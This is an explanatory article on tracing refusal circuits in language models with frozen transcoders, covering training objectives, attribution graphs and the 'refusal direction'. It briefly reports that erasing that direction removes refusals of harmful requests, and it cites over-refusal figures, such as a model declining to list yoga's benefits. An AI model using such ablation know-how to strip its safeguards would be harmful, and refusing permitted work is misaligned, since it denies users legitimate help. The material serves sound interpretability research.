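# Tracing refusal circuits in instruction-tuned language models with frozen transcoders

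## Refusal, features and the idea of a transcoder

Chat assistants built on large language models refuse some requests. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes, want to know which steps inside the model produce these refusals. One of their tools is the transcoder, an auxiliary network that is trained to imitate one part of the language model using units that a person can often interpret. With a trained transcoder, they can trace the first word of a refusal back to the words in the prompt that triggered it.

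### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of documents. This pretraining produces a base model, but does not by itself teach the model to refuse requests. They then train it further on example replies and by rewarding the replies that people prefer. This second stage produces an instruction-tuned model and teaches it, among other things, to decline harmful requests.

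*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three ways a user's request can fail: the model writes a refusal, a classifier stops the request before or during generation, or a filter blocks the finished text. Only the written refusals have a mechanism inside the model to trace. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself wrote a refusal on a further 6.2%.

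### One request on its way through the network

*Refusal mechanisms* (Arditi and Obeso, 2023) studied Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta, by comparing requests such as "Tell me how to make a bomb" with harmless versions such as "Tell me how to make a pie".

Before the network runs, software wraps the request in a chat template, a few fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. It then cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position, a running total to which every layer adds. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer's work, here slightly simplified, as

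$$x^{\text{mid}}_{l,t} = x_{l,t} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_{l,h}(x_{l,1:t}), \qquad x_{l+1,t} = x^{\text{mid}}_{l,t} + \text{MLP}_l(x^{\text{mid}}_{l,t}),$$

where $l$ is the layer, $t$ the token position and $h$ an attention head. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. Each one gives a weight to every token up to its own position (these weights are its attention pattern) and adds a transformed blend of their vectors to the stream. The MLP layer, short for multi-layer perceptron, then works on each position alone: it passes the vector through a wide row of neurons and adds the outcome back. Because everything happens by addition, the vector at the end is the sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every head and MLP layer on the way. One can therefore ask of any component how much it contributed.

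In the bomb request, the harmful word comes a few template markers before the position where the reply starts. Arditi and Obeso used activation patching to look for the information that passes between the two positions. They ran the model on both requests, saved the internal activations, and reran the pie request with selected activations copied in from the bomb request. At one template marker just after the request, copying in an activation from the early to middle layers was enough to make the model refuse. It declined to explain "how to make a pie or any other harmful or illegal item", so the activation at that point evidently carried something like "harmful" but not "bomb". Attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Arditi and Obeso guessed that early layers form a representation of the task, early-to-middle layers compute whether it is harmful, and later layers use both to compose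 the reply.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) estimated how many independent dimensions the activations effectively use at the template token where the prompt ends and the reply begins. The estimates were between 8 and 15 for four open models, compared with more than 33 at ordinary text positions in three of them. After the last layer has added its output to the vector at this token, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For the bomb request, a token such as "I" gets the highest probability, the model appends it, and the computation repeats for the next token.

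### Why the first word is a usable measure

Refusals usually begin with one of a few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma 7B model from Google began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. They also made the base version of Llama-2-7B start its reply with a refusal phrase, which cut its rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The probabilities that base and chat models assign along a harmful answer differed far more over the first few tokens than later on, which suggests that much of what safety training changed in these models was the start of the reply.

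This regularity lets researchers score a refusal without generating any text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, collect the few tokens with which a given model tends to open its refusals into a set $R$, add up their probabilities, and take the log-odds:

$$\text{refusal metric} = \log \frac{P_R}{1 - P_R}, \qquad P_R = \sum_{t \in R} p_t.$$

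A value above zero means that a refusal opening is more likely than all other openings together. The earlier post by Arditi and Obeso used an even simpler measure, the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model whose refusals usually start with "I". They trace backwards from that word and call it a good proxy for the initial decision to refuse.

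The first word of a reply is only a proxy for refusal. A reply may open helpfully and decline later, as in the example "I can help with writing, but I cannot write fake reviews" from *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026). Arditi and colleagues also show replies from altered models that begin with a refusal and then supply the harmful content. In a multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), adding a "harm" direction to the activations raised the probability of refusal words at the layer where it was added, but the gain faded within about two layers and was gone at the output. Repeating the addition at every new token brought refusals back. Measuring only the first word would have missed this effect.

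Reasoning models write out a train of thought before they answer, so a refusal could be traced from the first word of the reasoning or the first word of the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that activations at the first thinking token already closely predict whether the final reply will be a refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly the layers of six Qwen models push towards refusal words on harmful and harmless prompts. The extra push on harmful prompts stayed weak throughout the reasoning and jumped at the start of the visible answer. The start of the answer therefore looks like the better place to trace from, even if a classifier could predict the result much earlier.

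### The refusal direction, and what it means to mediate

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. They computed it as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Erasing this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous. Later work complicates this single-direction account. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

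"Mediated", the word in the paper's title, is a stronger claim than "correlated". An internal feature correlates with refusal if its activation predicts whether the model will refuse. It mediates refusal if the prompt affects the reply through that activation. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change the feature inside the model, keep the prompt the same, and see whether the reply changes.

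A model may have a feature that tracks harm perfectly but make little use of it for refusing. Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless prompts using the base models' activations. Instruction tuning did not systematically improve this separation, but it increased the MLP layers' harm-selective push towards refusal words in all 18 pairs. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) observes this distinction by reporting only behaviour, largely because the evidence behind its own internal probe was correlational.

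Arditi and Obeso identified six attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat that can trigger refusal. Copying these heads' activations from harmful requests and amplifying them made the model refuse harmless requests outright. Disabling the same heads on a harmful request changed little, and the model still refused firmly. The heads were therefore sufficient for refusal but not necessary, presumably because other pathways in the model also lead to refusal.

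### What the direction leaves unexplained

Changing a model's activations along a direction can switch refusal on or off, but knowing the direction does not tell us how the model arrives at a refusal. Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of their directions is unclear, and that they might represent "harm" or "danger" as much as refusal. This doubt is reasonable, since Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and showed by intervention that the two can be separated.

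It is also unclear which components write the direction. Arditi and colleagues examined this only in a small model, Qwen 1.8B, where the eight attention heads that contributed most to it normally attend to the instruction. Two papers from October 2026 appear to disagree about the general case. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) finds large contributions from attention heads and smaller, more diffuse ones from MLP layers. Weng and colleagues find that MLP layers do most of the writing, especially in the last quarter of the network. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. The first paper measures what each component adds along the refusal direction, up to the layer where that direction is read, whereas Weng and colleagues measure the push towards refusal *words*, through to the end of the network. Attention heads could write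 the direction midway through the network, and late MLP layers could then turn it into words. This fits one of Weng and colleagues' interventions, in which altering upstream attention shifted the refusal score and resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of the shift.

To test what in a prompt drives refusal, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3, an open model. The model's moral judgments shifted further as the swap included more moral content. Refusal shifted no further once the swap included a single harm direction, and about three-quarters of what drove it lay outside the moral content. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on broader moral content, so what drives refusal may vary between model families.

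### Circuits, features and transcoders

Answering questions of this kind requires finding a circuit, a small part of the model's computation that accounts for most of a given behaviour. A circuit consists of identifiable units and the connections between them. A refusal circuit would run from particular words in the prompt, through intermediate steps, to the word "I" in the reply.

Neurons make poor units of analysis because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. Researchers therefore train a sparse dictionary, a large collection of new units, called features, of which only a few are active on any one token. To name a feature, they read the passages of text that activate it and look for a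 common theme, which many but not all features have. The dictionary that Lindsey and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one of the two main ways to build a dictionary. It learns to reconstruct an activation vector as a sum of a few features. This shows which concepts are present at one point in the network, but not how the neurons in an MLP layer turn the concepts it receives into the concepts it outputs.

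Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose that on one input this feature, just before an MLP layer, activates another feature just after the layer. Testing that input alone can't show whether an English surname would also have activated the later feature, or whether the later feature is inactive on some other inputs where the Polish surname feature is active. This is because the neurons in between behave differently on different inputs.

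A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using sparse features. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation state. In studying refusal, an SAE might reveal one feature for dangerous chemicals and another for declining requests, while a transcoder can also show whether the first feeds the second, and how strongly. Because the approximation is imperfect, what it shows about the original model is a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues therefore test their hypotheses by intervening on features in the original model, the same test used for mediation.

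### Three meanings of "frozen"

A transcoder trains on examples of MLP inputs and outputs from a frozen language model. Only the transcoder's weights change, so the language model's refusal behavior is the same after the study as before.

The transcoder is frozen during analysis too. The software package *circuit-tracer* applies pretrained transcoders to any prompt the user supplies. Each feature reads from the residual stream with one vector and writes to it with another. Because these vectors are fixed, the direct connection between an earlier feature and a later one at the same token position is the same for every prompt. It is the product of the earlier feature's writing vector and the later feature's reading vector. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, notes that the connection is constant only along paths through MLP layers. If the path passes through attention,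 the connection depends on the prompt.

When researchers trace a single reply, "frozen" refers to attention. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) fix the attention patterns at their values for that prompt, along with the divisors the model uses to rescale its vectors, so that the direct effects of features on one another add up. The trace then accounts for the information that attention heads moved between tokens, but not for why they attended to those tokens. This limits the method's use for studying refusal, because if refusal depends largely on the heads that pick out harmful words, the trace leaves part of the decision unexplained.

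## How a transcoder is trained and then frozen

A researcher who traces a refusal can only find features that the transcoder contains. Those features depend on the training objective, the size of the dictionary and the training text.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Dunefsky and colleagues define a transcoder for a single MLP layer. Let $x$ be the vector that enters the layer at one token position. The transcoder turns $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$, and turns that list into a prediction of the layer's output:

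$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each feature has a reading vector, which is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. The feature's activation is the dot product of this vector with $x$, plus a bias, and the ReLU replaces a negative result with zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each feature has a writing vector, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The prediction is the sum of all the writing vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a bias. A transcoder usually has many more features than $x$ has entries, so separate concepts can have separate features.

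Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term of the training loss is the squared distance between the MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all feature activations times a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate prediction. In a sparse autoencoder, the error term instead compares the autoencoder's output with its own input.

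### One training step

The training examples come from running the frozen language model on a large amount of text and recording the MLP layer's input and output at each token. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store these pairs in a buffer and draw from it at random, so that each batch mixes tokens from many texts. They discard tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of which are the first token of a text.

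The table below works through a toy example with invented numbers. Each vector has two entries, the transcoder has three features, and the decoder has no bias. The input is $(1, 2)$.

| Feature | Reading vector | Bias | Value before ReLU | Activation | Writing vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
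| 3 | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to a prediction of $(1, 1)$. If the real MLP layer produced $(1.2, 0.9)$, the squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.05$. The activations sum to 1.5, so with $\lambda = 0.01$ the penalty is 0.015 and the loss is 0.065.

The training step then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Feature 1 writes to the first coordinate, where the prediction was too low, so its reading vector and bias change to make it more active on inputs like this one. Feature 2 writes to the second coordinate, where the prediction was too high, so it becomes a little less active. Both writing vectors also move towards the missing $(0.2, -0.1)$. Feature 3 was inactive, so its parameters don't change. With a step size of 0.01, the prediction for the same input becomes about $(1.10, 0.98)$ and the loss falls to about 0.033.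 In a real run, each step averages over many tokens. Zhuo and colleagues use 32,768 per step and take about 98,000 steps.

### How the activation function controls sparsity

With ReLU, a feature is active whenever its value is above zero, so most of the sparsity has to come from the L1 penalty. The penalty reduces the value of every active feature. This brings weak features to zero, but it also makes the activations of strong features that are important for the prediction too small.

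TopK keeps the $k$ largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$ in the toy example, only feature 2 would stay active and the prediction would be $(0, 1)$. The developer sets the number of active features directly, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. The drawback is that tokens that are hard to represent get no more features than easy ones.

JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold $\theta$, which is itself adjusted by training:

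$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.6 for every feature in the toy example, feature 1 would drop out and feature 2 would keep its full activation of 1, so strong activations don't shrink. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) combines JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active features. Because that number changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, and training uses an approximate one instead. The number of active features can still be hard to control. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active features per token across all layers, but the penalty weakened as the count neared the target, and the run ended at 452.

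Whatever the activation function, a feature that is never active gets no useful gradient, like feature 3 above, and may stay inactive for good. Developers call such features dead. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that reactivates any feature that has been inactive for 10 million tokens. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, 41.2% of the JumpReLU features were dead at the end of training, against about 3% with TopK, but the two runs used different losses to reactivate dead features.

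### Measuring the imitation

The usual measure of sparsity is the average number of active features per token, written $L_0$. For accuracy, many papers report the fraction of variance unexplained. With $y$ for the real output of the MLP layer, $\hat{y}$ for the prediction and $\bar{y}$ for the average output,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert_2^2}.$$

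A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1. The variance explained is one minus this number.

Zhuo and colleagues compared several CLT designs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. The most accurate, with 360 active features per token, left 27% of the variance unexplained. That figure is an average, and the layers differ widely. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36, and below 4% in the last layer. This complicates the study of refusal, because the patching experiments on Llama-2 suggested that early-to-middle layers detect whether a request is harmful.

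Variance also counts every error equally, whether or not it affects what the model writes. A third measure accounts for that effect. Researchers replace the MLP layer with the transcoder, run the model on ordinary text, and record how much worse it becomes at predicting the next token. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tune a few of their dictionaries with a loss that includes the change in the model's output probabilities.

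Replacing all MLP layers at once is a harder test because errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues did this in an 18-layer model, and with their largest dictionary the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They chose prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text. Still, a transcoder of this quality can't replace the MLPs on its own, so when researchers trace a particular prompt, they add back the part of the MLP output it misses as error nodes.

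### Transcoders compared with sparse autoencoders

Two earlier papers had suggested transcoders, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to study them in detail. They used GPT2-small (120 million parameters) and two Pythia models (410 million and 1.4 billion), and found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, accuracy and interpretability.

To compare interpretability, they ran a blind test on 50 random features from a transcoder for one layer of the 410-million-parameter model and 50 from an SAE trained on the inputs to the same MLP layer. They shuffled the features and looked at the passages that activated each one most. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, too small a difference to favor either at this sample size. However, 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context,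 compared with only 6 of the transcoder features. A later comparison by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), which Zhuo and colleagues cite, found transcoder features to be more interpretable than SAE features.

Researchers have since applied transcoders to much larger models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer to study how five Qwen-3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, plan a word ahead. They found features for a word such as "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article "an". When they set these features to zero, the models became worse at choosing "an". Transcoder features can therefore capture steps that the model uses, at least in simple tasks.

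### One transcoder per layer, or one across layers

Dunefsky and colleagues' design gives each MLP layer its own transcoder. In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature still reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate writing vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Leaving out biases, the two predictions for layer $\ell$ are

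$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell}_{\text{per-layer}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell}, \qquad \hat{y}^{\,\ell}_{\text{CLT}} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell$.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are used because language models often process one concept over several layers. Separate transcoders may then need a similar feature in each of those layers, and a trace would run through a long chain of near-duplicates. A CLT can represent the whole chain with one feature.

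All layers of a CLT train together. The error term is the sum of the squared errors over all layers, and the sparsity term is

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c \,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert \, a_i^{\ell}\right),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all of feature $i$'s writing vectors into one and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one. A feature therefore costs about the same whether it is strongly or very strongly active, and the penalty behaves roughly like a count of active features. The activation is multiplied by the length of the writing vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the writing vectors, with no change in the output.

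CLTs do yield smaller circuits. When McDougall and colleagues traced one prompt through a Gemma model with both kinds of transcoder, the CLT needed fewer features to account for any given share of the influence on the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues also found that, in the 18-layer model, CLTs matched the original model's next token more often than per-layer transcoders did.

A model with $L$ layers needs $L$ decoder matrices for per-layer transcoders and $L(L+1)/2$ for a CLT. Qwen3-8B-Base has 36 layers, so it needs 36 matrices for per-layer transcoders and 666 for a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT's simpler circuits justify the extra resources, but they stress that per-layer transcoders still produce useful insights.

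CLTs may also misrepresent the model's computation, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the output of a much later MLP layer even if the model itself computes that output in several steps. Lange and colleagues argue in a 2026 post, cited in *Cross-Layer TopK*, that training favors such unfaithful circuits. A refusal graph could then show a feature for dangerous chemicals leading straight to the refusal, although the model first combined it with other evidence of harm. The natural way to check such a graph is to intervene in the original model.

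### Four training recipes

| | Language model | Type | Features | Sparsity | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Per-layer | 131,072 per layer | TopK, 128 per layer | 10 billion tokens of RedPajama-V2 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT | Up to 30 million in total | JumpReLU with tanh penalty | Not listed here |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Per-layer; CLT for 270M and 1B | About 16,000 to 256,000 per layer | JumpReLU with a target count | Pretraining text, then chats |
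| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT | 32,768 per layer | TopK, 360 across all layers | 3.2 billion tokens of mixed text |

Zhao and colleagues released their Llama transcoders, which they trained on 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs. Outside researchers can't repeat the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku directly, because the model is not public.

Gemma Scope 2 is a more practical starting point for studying refusal in an open model. Google DeepMind released it in December 2025 under a licence that permits free reuse. It has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, in both their pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The standard transcoders come in two widths and with about 10 or 100 active features per token. The *Gemma Scope 2* demonstration page on the website Neuronpedia (Google DeepMind, 2025) presents safety-relevant features in the instruction-tuned 27B model. Cross-layer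 transcoders exist only for the two smallest models, so anyone studying the 27B model has to use per-layer ones.

Many of the Gemma transcoders have a skip connection, an additional matrix that maps the input straight to the output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x.$$

Part of an MLP layer's computation is roughly linear. The skip connection's matrix can model that part, so the features can be used for the rest. McDougall and colleagues report that skip connections lower the unexplained variance at a given number of active features, for both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders.

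Zhuo and colleagues let the number of active features vary by layer, because some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. An ordinary TopK CLT with 360 active features in total would give each of the 36 layers 10. Their version scores each feature by multiplying its activation by the length of its joined writing vectors, then keeps the 360 highest-scoring features across all layers. After training, most layers between 10 and 22 had 12 to 14 active features per token, and the last layer had fewer than one. The unexplained variance fell only slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%. The circuits improved more visibly, as the share of influence that ran from the prompt to the predicted token entirely through features, without passing through error nodes, rose from 0.577 to 0.617.

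The last nine layers became slightly worse, by up to 2.2 percentage points, because the pooled selection left them with fewer active features. These layers are the last quarter of the network, where Weng and colleagues found that MLP layers did most of the pushing towards refusal words. A CLT with better average accuracy may therefore be no better for the final steps of a refusal. Zhuo and colleagues tested a base model on general text, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

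### Why the training text should include chats

Web pages have no template markers and contain few harmful requests, so a dictionary trained only on web pages may lack the features behind a refusal.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this with SAEs for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one SAE on the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. On chats, the chat SAE explained slightly more of the variance than the Pile SAE (81% versus 75%). They then measured how well a few features from each SAE could reconstruct the model's refusal direction. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

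The features also differed in meaning. The chat SAE had features that were active on the template markers at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. In the Pile SAE, the feature closest to the refusal direction was often active on harmful words, such as "bomb", and seemed to represent harm in general. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE of this size to learn a feature for them.

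They had also wrapped the Pile texts in the chat template, so the training data for both SAEs contained the template's markers. The difference therefore came from the conversations themselves. The training text even mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

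This was one small model with a single SAE per dataset, but a study of Gemma points the same way. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that additional training of the SAEs on chats raised the cosine similarity between the reconstructed refusal direction and the original from 0.86 to 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). The SAEs scored about the same before and after this training on the general test of how well the model predicts text with the SAE in place, so general quality measures can miss a weakness that matters for refusal.

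Zhao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for transcoders, since training their Llama transcoders further on LMSYS-Chat-1M brought no consistent improvement. However, they tested whether the resulting graphs helped to detect errors in logic and arithmetic, and there is little reason to expect chats to help with that. The evidence on refusal comes from SAEs. Extending it to transcoders is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because both kinds of dictionary can only learn concepts that occur in their training text.

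For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues further trained the pretrained models' dictionaries on conversations. The user prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and a second public collection, and the Gemma models wrote the replies. Kissane and colleagues had proposed having the model write its own replies as a possible improvement on LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose replies come from many different chatbots.

### What freezing secures

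In a frozen transcoder, each feature keeps the same reading and writing vectors on every prompt, and only its activation changes. If the same feature is active on a request for bomb instructions and on a harmless question about fireworks, the transcoder has detected the same pattern in both. Researchers can therefore compare a refused request with an answered one feature by feature, and reuse feature labels across traces.

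Some properties of a frozen feature don't depend on any prompt. Multiplying its writing vector by the matrix that produces the logits shows which tokens it directly promotes or suppresses. Dunefsky and colleagues use a similar method, which they call de-embedding, to find how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate a feature. They multiply the feature's reading vector by each token's starting vector. For one feature in the first layer of GPT2-small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so they concluded that it responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. De-embedding works best in early layers, before attention heads and MLP layers have added much to the starting vectors.

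Even after a transcoder is frozen, a feature's number is meaningful only within its own dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. In one case, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to break down activations, not as a list of the features the model truly uses.

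More training data helps, but the reconstruction loss doesn't reliably show how much is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on little data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often came close to the reference early on, while the features kept changing. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Zhuo and colleagues stopped at 3.2 billion tokens because the reconstruction loss had levelled off, but that alone doesn't show that the features had stopped changing.

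A claim that a certain feature drives refusal therefore applies to only one dictionary until someone finds a matching feature in another. Gemma Scope 2 allows this check in a few cases because it includes some transcoders that differ only in their random starting weights.

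## How a refusal is traced through a frozen transcoder

A trace explains one word of one reply. Researchers give the model a prompt that it refuses, pick the first word of the refusal, and work backwards through the transcoder's features to the words of the prompt. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are mostly features, and each edge shows how much one node contributed to another on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues developed this procedure from an earlier method by Dunefsky and colleagues.

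### Building a model that can be traced

Researchers first run the prompt through the original model and record the input and output of every MLP layer at every token, the attention patterns, and the normalisation divisors. They then pass the MLP inputs to the frozen transcoders to get the active features for each token, typically around a hundred.

One could then replace the MLP outputs with the transcoders' predictions and rerun the model, with its attention heads working as usual. Ameisen and colleagues call this the replacement model. Theirs matched the 18-layer model's next token in only about half of cases. Agreement depends heavily on the model and the prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), a replacement model for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, using that paper's own task prompts. The 50% figure was measured on uncertain tokens.

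A replacement model that answers differently is of little use for studying a refusal, since there may be no refusal left to explain. Researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model, which applies to a single prompt. At each layer $\ell$ and token $t$, they compute what the transcoder missed,

$$e_{\ell,t} = \text{MLP}_\ell(x_{\ell,t}) - \hat{y}_{\ell,t},$$

and add this error vector back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their recorded values. On this prompt, the local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and logits as the original.

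This exact match is no evidence that the features are right, because even a useless transcoder would achieve it. The error vectors would contain the entire MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. The replacement model can differ from the original model as soon as someone changes an activation.

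### Why the frozen model is linear

The residual stream vector is the sum of everything earlier components have added. In the local replacement model, the token's starting vector and the error vectors are constants. A feature adds its writing vector multiplied by its activation. An attention head takes vectors from earlier tokens, multiplies them by a fixed matrix and by its attention weights, and adds the result. This step is linear because the attention weights are held constant. Normalization is also linear because it divides by a recorded number.

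The value of a feature before its activation function is the dot product of its reading vector with this sum, plus a bias. For a target feature $t$, it is therefore

$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s},$$

where $s$ runs over the earlier nodes and $a_s$ is the activation of node $s$ (set to 1 for starting vectors and error nodes). The edge from $s$ to $t$ is one term of the sum:

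$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The derivative is the same whatever value $a_s$ takes, so the edges into a feature, together with its bias, add up exactly to its value. In a nonlinear model, multiplying an activation by a derivative would only estimate the contribution. The sum is exact only because the transcoders bypass the neurons of the original MLP layers.

The sum is linear up to the target feature's activation function, which is nonlinear because the feature is active only if $h_t$ exceeds its threshold.

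The derivative can be written in terms of the model's weights. Let $d_s$ be the source's writing vector and $r_t$ the target's reading vector. Leaving out the divisors,

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{p} r_t^{\top}\, \pi_p\, d_s,$$

where $p$ runs over all paths from the source to the target that use only attention heads and the residual stream. The matrix $\pi_p$ is the product of the steps along the path. Staying in the residual stream for one layer leaves the vector unchanged, and passing through a head multiplies it by the attention weight and the head's matrix. A cross-layer transcoder has one such sum for each layer the source writes to before the target reads, and the sums are added together.

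A backward pass is the operation that computes gradients during training. One backward pass from the target gives all its incoming edges without anyone having to list the paths, provided the software blocks gradients through the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the divisors. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of active features.

### What depends on the prompt

Dunefsky and colleagues split a direct connection between two features at the same token into the source's activation, which depends on the prompt, and the fixed weight $d_s \cdot r_t$. When the connection passes through an attention head, the head's matrix is also fixed, but its attention weight depends on the prompt.

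Many fixed weights are misleading, which makes it hard to use them to answer general questions, such as which features can ever activate "harmful request". Because so many features share one residual stream, two unrelated features can have a large weight between them by accident, even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They checked about 150 million tokens and found that a substantial share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together.

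Their partial remedy multiplies the fixed weight $V_{st}$ by a measure of how strongly the source is active when the target is:

$$V_{st}^{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

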